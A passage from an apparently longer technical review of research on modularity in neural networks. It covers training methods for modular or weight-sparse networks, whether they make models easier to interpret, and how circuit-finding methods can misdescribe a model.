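The third task puts an adjective after the changed word, as in "this bad dish" and "these bad dishes", so both prompts end with the same adjective. Its attributions in the first layer were exactly zero. This is probably because the model's first MLP receives only the current token, which is the same in both prompts. Li and Li leave the cause open, and one of their tests seems to count against this explanation. When they inserted a random word before the noun, the first layer contained about as many of the top neurons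 as before. The explanation could be right only if the inserted words differed between the two prompts.

Two tasks can therefore share neurons in a trained model partly because their inputs are similar, and they would have shared neurons even without training. To show that an overlap emerged through training, researchers need to compare each model with an untrained copy of itself. GPT-2 can't serve as that baseline because it is a trained model of a different size. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison and found that in untrained networks, the top 1% of neurons for different functions overlapped by about 1%, the amount expected by chance. The overlaps within each kind of function appeared only with training. Their tests mostly used different words, which may be why they found no overlap beyond chance before training.

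Training also increased the overlap that Li and Li had found at the start. The overlap stayed near 15% for 17 steps, jumped by 7 points at step 19, fluctuated between 24% and 44%, and jumped by another 15 points at step 80, to between 53% and 61%. A second run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. So "emerges" fairly describes most of the final overlap, though some was present before training.

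The membership of the shared set was much less stable than the amount of overlap. In one run, 2,303 neurons were in the shared set at some point in the first 85 steps, but only 165 were in it at both step 24 and step 80. The exact size of the jumps is uncertain. Li and Li recorded odd and even steps differently, which created an artificial alternation in that run, and around step 115 the overlap fell and rose again by about 15 points for no known reason.

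Li and Li analyse two runs of one small model over at most 165 training steps, while models of this family normally train for 143,000. Only the language tasks changed in this way. The model had not learned the physical or social tasks, and apart from a brief burst, the physical tasks overlapped with each other no more than with tasks from other domains. The experiment therefore can't show how the four domains of the larger models formed. Zhang and colleagues followed a much longer stretch of training and found that the functions of their groups were largely stable after about 15% of it, while the functions of single neurons took about 75% to stabilise.

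Li and Li argue that interference cannot be the origin of the modules, because the overlap existed before the model had learned anything. But interference would explain why different kinds of task use separate neurons, not why two nearly identical tasks share them. Their data suggest that different kinds of task became less separate during this early period. According to an appendix, the overlap between the language and physical domains seems to have risen from 6% to 18%, and each one's overlap with the social domain also roughly tripled.

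## Training networks to be modular, and whether this makes them easier to understand

Ordinary training can give different tasks different neurons, but a researcher usually needs a list of the tasks to find them. Several groups have therefore changed the training itself, hoping for networks whose parts are visible in the wiring and easy to understand. The argument for doing so has five premises:

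1. Training can divide a network into groups of units that interact only weakly, without making it much worse at its task.
2. Each group does a job that a person could describe.
3. A person or a program can work out how each group does its job.
4. Explanations of the groups, and of the few connections between them, add up to an explanation of the whole network.
5. Either the networks that people actually use can be trained this way, or the results carry over to them.

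Weak connections between groups don't guarantee the other properties expected of modules, such as separate functions. In Béna and Goodman's networks, for example, two halves with few links between them could still mix their functions.

### Networks that can be read from a diagram

Liu, Gan and Tegmark designed BIMT, which combines L1 regularization, a cost on distance and swaps of units' positions, to make feedforward networks readable. In *Seeing is Believing*, they tried it on mathematical formulas, simple classification problems and arithmetic tasks. Take a formula that has natural steps, such as the distance between two points:

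$$y=\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$$

A network can compute the first square from $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone and the second from $x_3$ and $x_4$ alone, then combine them. If training removes every connection this computation doesn't need, a diagram of the network shows two separate bundles of lines that meet near the output. Someone who had never seen the formula could work out its structure from the diagram.

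Liu, Gan and Tegmark report that their diagrams revealed the structure of formulas. This is the most direct way for modularity to make a network easier to understand, because the diagram needs little further analysis. But it only works if the diagram is simple enough to read by eye, and their networks were small.

The search for useful swaps also takes more computation as networks grow. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) estimates the work as the number of units in a layer, times the number considered for swapping, times the number of layers. With 1,000 units, 100 candidates and ten layers, each search takes a million steps. Even the recurrent network that Liu and colleagues later trained with BIMT had only 400 units.

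### Penalizing connections between clusters

Golechha and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no swaps. They divide the units on each side of a weight matrix into $k$ clusters and calculate the share of the squared weights that lies inside clusters:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

If the clusters are equal in size and the weights have no structure, $C$ is about $1/k$. Their program divided a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 into two clusters with a $C$ of 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Filan and colleagues had also found weak clusters.

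To make a network modular, they subtract $\lambda C$ from the loss, so gradient descent favours weights inside clusters. They assign the units to four equal clusters before training. It makes little difference which units go in which cluster, presumably because the units of a layer are interchangeable until training gives them different roles.

A one-layer transformer still learned a simple task perfectly when every weight matrix was completely clustered. The task was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock.

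They used circuit size as a proxy for ease of understanding. For each class in CIFAR-10, a program removed the connections that the network didn't need. The remaining circuits had on average 61% more weights in an ordinary network than in a clustered one. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights ran between clusters, so the loss of those weights cannot explain the difference.

However, the clusters were no more specialised than groups of units in ordinary networks. One cluster in the CIFAR-10 network was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but the ordinary network had specialised groups too. In a version of the language model Gemma fine-tuned on chemistry questions, hardly any clusters specialised in a category of question, with or without the penalty, and the clustered model performed worse. For 80% of the samples given to a clustered GPT-2, no single cluster could produce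 the right answer by itself.

An earlier paper on this work is titled *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (2024), but the 2025 paper concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected." A smaller circuit leaves less to analyse, but ten weights with no pattern can be harder to explain than a hundred weights that follow one.

### Transformers with almost no connections

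Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed far more connections. They trained small language models on Python code, and in the sparsest ones only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually lowering the share they kept from 100% to the target.

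This procedure doesn't reward modules. The idea is that a neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many computations at once, so each task should need only a small circuit.

To test this, they wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program learned which neurons and channels to keep and fixed the others at their average activity. (A channel is one of the numbers that pass between the model's layers or through its attention.) The resulting circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

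The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with equal loss on ordinary text prediction. Removing only a task's circuit from the network severely harmed performance on that task. However, a small circuit is not necessarily a module, because the small circuits for two tasks could share most of their neurons.

Making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making it wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, improved both, probably because there were then more possible places for the connections.

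The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head copies the second neuron's value from wherever the first was active. At the end of the quoted text, this supplies the type of the opening mark, and the model outputs the matching closing mark.

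The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand it without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model closes two brackets. A simple list of the same length has one opening bracket and averages 0.1, so the model closes one. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average also falls to 0.1, and the model should mistakenly close only one bracket.

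Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then observed it in the complete model. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake. Long lists caused errors even in dense models of similar ability.

Predicting mistakes on new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components they left out of the explanation had another 1,217. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task. In more complex tasks, a concept was often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

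Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" that one accepts because the circuits are so clean. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes it as challenging to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

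### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The 16-fold difference depends on the program that finds the circuits, and this program can produce circuits the model doesn't use. Drori (2026) repeated the experiment in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, although on one of three tasks only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was modest.

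Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the model had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Nothing in the stories would teach a model this rule, yet the program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Learning which nodes to keep can create an ability that the full model lacks, as with the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues.

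A more realistic task had the same problem. The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model did not rely on this trick, since it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences.

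The program can also exploit normalization, a step that rescales activity inside the model. Removing most nodes shrinks the total activity, so normalization amplifies what remains, and a few weak contributions can seem to be enough. When Drori kept the full model's scale, the circuits became much larger.

These results cast doubt on the 16-fold figure more than on the circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand, whose predictions held in the complete model. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori faults the search method, not sparse training. A commenter on the post suggests a stricter test, in which the circuit must still work when an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch back on.

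Researchers can also try to explain single weights instead of circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that this worked for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers, a far larger share than in dense ones. Zero weights need no explanation, so these explanations cover a large part of each network. But one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, and researchers still have to combine thousands of small explanations into an account of what the model does.

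### Parts that can be recombined

Less extreme sparsity can also separate functions if the tasks are known. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to take two binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and output $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$, each through its own output units.

They switched off every weight in turn and measured the effect on each of the five answers. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's total effect that falls on answer $r$, the weight's specialisation is:

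$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\frac15}{1-\frac15}$$

A weight scores 1 if it affects only one answer, 0.375 if it affects two equally, and 0 if it affects all five equally. The calculation counts a weight's effect on an answer only if it is among the largest quarter of effects on that answer. The score for a block of weights is the average of these values, with more influential weights counting for more.

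With an L1 penalty, the deepest block of hidden weights scored 0.88, compared with 0.28 without a penalty. An L0.5 penalty, which sums the square roots of the weights' absolute values, also produced small, specialised parts. An L2 penalty produced much larger, less specialised parts. The first block stayed fairly unspecialised even with the L1 penalty.

The specialisation near the output is less surprising than the score makes it look. Each answer has its own output units, so a unit in the last hidden layer that keeps only a few outgoing connections will often affect just one answer. The weights leading into that unit then affect only that answer.

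In a more demanding test, Shi and colleagues combined the parts in a new arrangement. To compute $a(a+b)$, they kept only the weights for addition, ran the network, and turned its output back into binary digits. They then fed this sum and $a$ into the part for multiplication. With the stronger L1 penalties, the result was at least as accurate as the full network's answer, without retraining. Computing $a^2+ab$ instead worked about as well. This is good evidence that one part adds and the other multiplies.

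However, parts from a network trained without a penalty could be recombined too. They were much larger, so the penalty mainly made the parts smaller. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy relative to the full network trained with the same penalty, so their results don't show how much the penalty itself reduced accuracy. They also didn't test whether people found the smaller parts easier to understand.

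### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, got modules by adding noise to units during training. Real neurons vary more when they are more active, so the researchers let the variance of the noise depend on a unit's activity $h$:

$$\text{variance}\propto|h|^{\alpha}$$

The network had to learn four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. With constant noise ($\alpha=0$), the wiring mixed the four inputs. With noise whose variance grew with the activity ($\alpha=1$) or its square ($\alpha=2$), the network developed a separate channel for each function.

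A small linear network shows why mixing can increase the error. Suppose two hidden units carry two inputs to two outputs, and only one input is active at a time, with a value of 1. If each input has its own unit, one unit has an activity of 1 and the other has 0. With $\alpha=1$, the noise then adds an error of 1 (in units of the noise strength). If the network instead spreads each input over both units and separates them again afterwards, both units have an activity of about 0.71, and the error is about 1.41. With constant noise, the error is 2 in both cases, because the idle unit is as noisy as the active one.

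Dropout is also a form of noise that grows with activity, since switching off a very active unit has a larger effect than switching off a quiet one. Dropout promoted modular wiring in the experiments of Qian and colleagues. This may help explain why Filan and colleagues found their most clustered networks after training with dropout, although near-copies of units could also have contributed to the clustering.

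The researchers also derived a penalty that has a similar effect without randomness. It multiplies each squared weight by the squared activity of the unit that the connection comes from. With this penalty, a researcher could have learned from the weights alone where a task needed to combine information. When the task required mixing two of the inputs before applying the four functions, the network mixed them only in the first layer, and when it required mixing two of the results, the network did so only in the last layer.

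This approach has two main drawbacks. In small networks, stronger noise made the wiring more modular but increased errors. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples that are close together in all the inputs. If ten values of each input are enough, four inputs have 10,000 combinations and eight have 100 million.

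L1 regularization did not produce modules in a linear version of this task, which seems to contradict Shi and colleagues. L1 tends to leave most units idle, because sending a signal through one unit takes two weights of 1, for a penalty of 2, while spreading it over four units takes eight weights of 0.5, for a penalty of 4. Differences in how the studies measure modularity may partly explain the conflict. Qian and colleagues look for groups of units with similar inputs, and they report that their measure becomes unstable with L1. Shi and colleagues score individual weights, so a single chain of connections can count as fully specialised.

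### Competition between groups of units

Rossigneux and Haroun divided a layer into four modules and, for each picture, switched off all but the most active one. They put no constraint on the weights. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with the penalty of Golechha and colleagues, on photographs in 100 classes. Mutual information measures how much the most active module reveals about the picture's class, and its maximum for four modules is 1.39. The last two columns show how much more accuracy was lost, when each module was removed, on the classes that mostly used it than on other classes.

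| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information | Difference in middle layer (points) | Difference in last hidden layer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Penalty on connections between clusters | 57.7% | 0.05 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 | 11.0 | 18.2 |

Competition made the modules far more informative about the class but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The ablation results were less impressive. Ablating a module in the middle layer reduced accuracy on its own classes about twice as much as on the others, compared with one and a half times as much under ordinary training, but the absolute gap was hardly larger than in the ordinary network.

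The penalty on connections gave the largest difference in the middle layer, but it divided the classes very unevenly, with fewer than three modules handling most of them. With competition, all four modules had a similar share. Competition during training also helped when the modules were used separately. When all modules stayed active during training and the program kept only one afterwards, accuracy was worse because the modules had come to depend on each other.

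### What modules may leave unexplained

Knowing that a module handles dogs doesn't explain how it recognises them. Splitting a language model with 1.3 million MLP neurons into four equal modules would leave 325,000 neurons in each, and each module could be as tangled inside as the original network. Smaller modules are easier to study one at a time, but more of the computation happens between them. Simon's rooms can each be summarised by an average temperature, but modules in a trained network may exchange much more than one number.

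Another objection is that networks may not compute with individual neurons. A concept can correspond to a direction, meaning a combination of activity across many neurons, and a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts by the activity patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The rest of the network can distinguish the concepts if only one is present at a time. But the first neuron takes part in all three and the second in two, so no grouping of the neurons into modules separates the concepts.

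Golechha and colleagues argue that modular wiring limits this problem. The number of nearly independent directions a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons. If it doubled with every neuron, a layer of 40 would have room for about a trillion directions, while four separate groups of ten would have room for about 4,000 in total, leaving far fewer places to search. But this holds only if later layers keep the groups separate, because a layer that reads from all of them can use combinations that span several groups.

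There is also evidence that neurons are better units of analysis than the objection implies. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to find meaningful directions in a model's activity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with these directions. They used this result to trace circuits through ordinary neurons. This makes analyzing neurons more promising, but even if a task uses few neurons, other tasks may use them too, and those neurons may not be more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the network.

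Finally, an explanation of a specially trained network may not apply to networks in use. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models with sparse weights, so they tried to link sparse models to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they switched the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

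The dense model therefore contains information about quotation marks that matches the sparse model's channel, but it could process it through a very different circuit. To save computing power, Gao and colleagues suggest building such sparse counterparts only for narrow, important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. They tested the bridges in a four-layer dense model, on two simple choices of punctuation and layout in Python.
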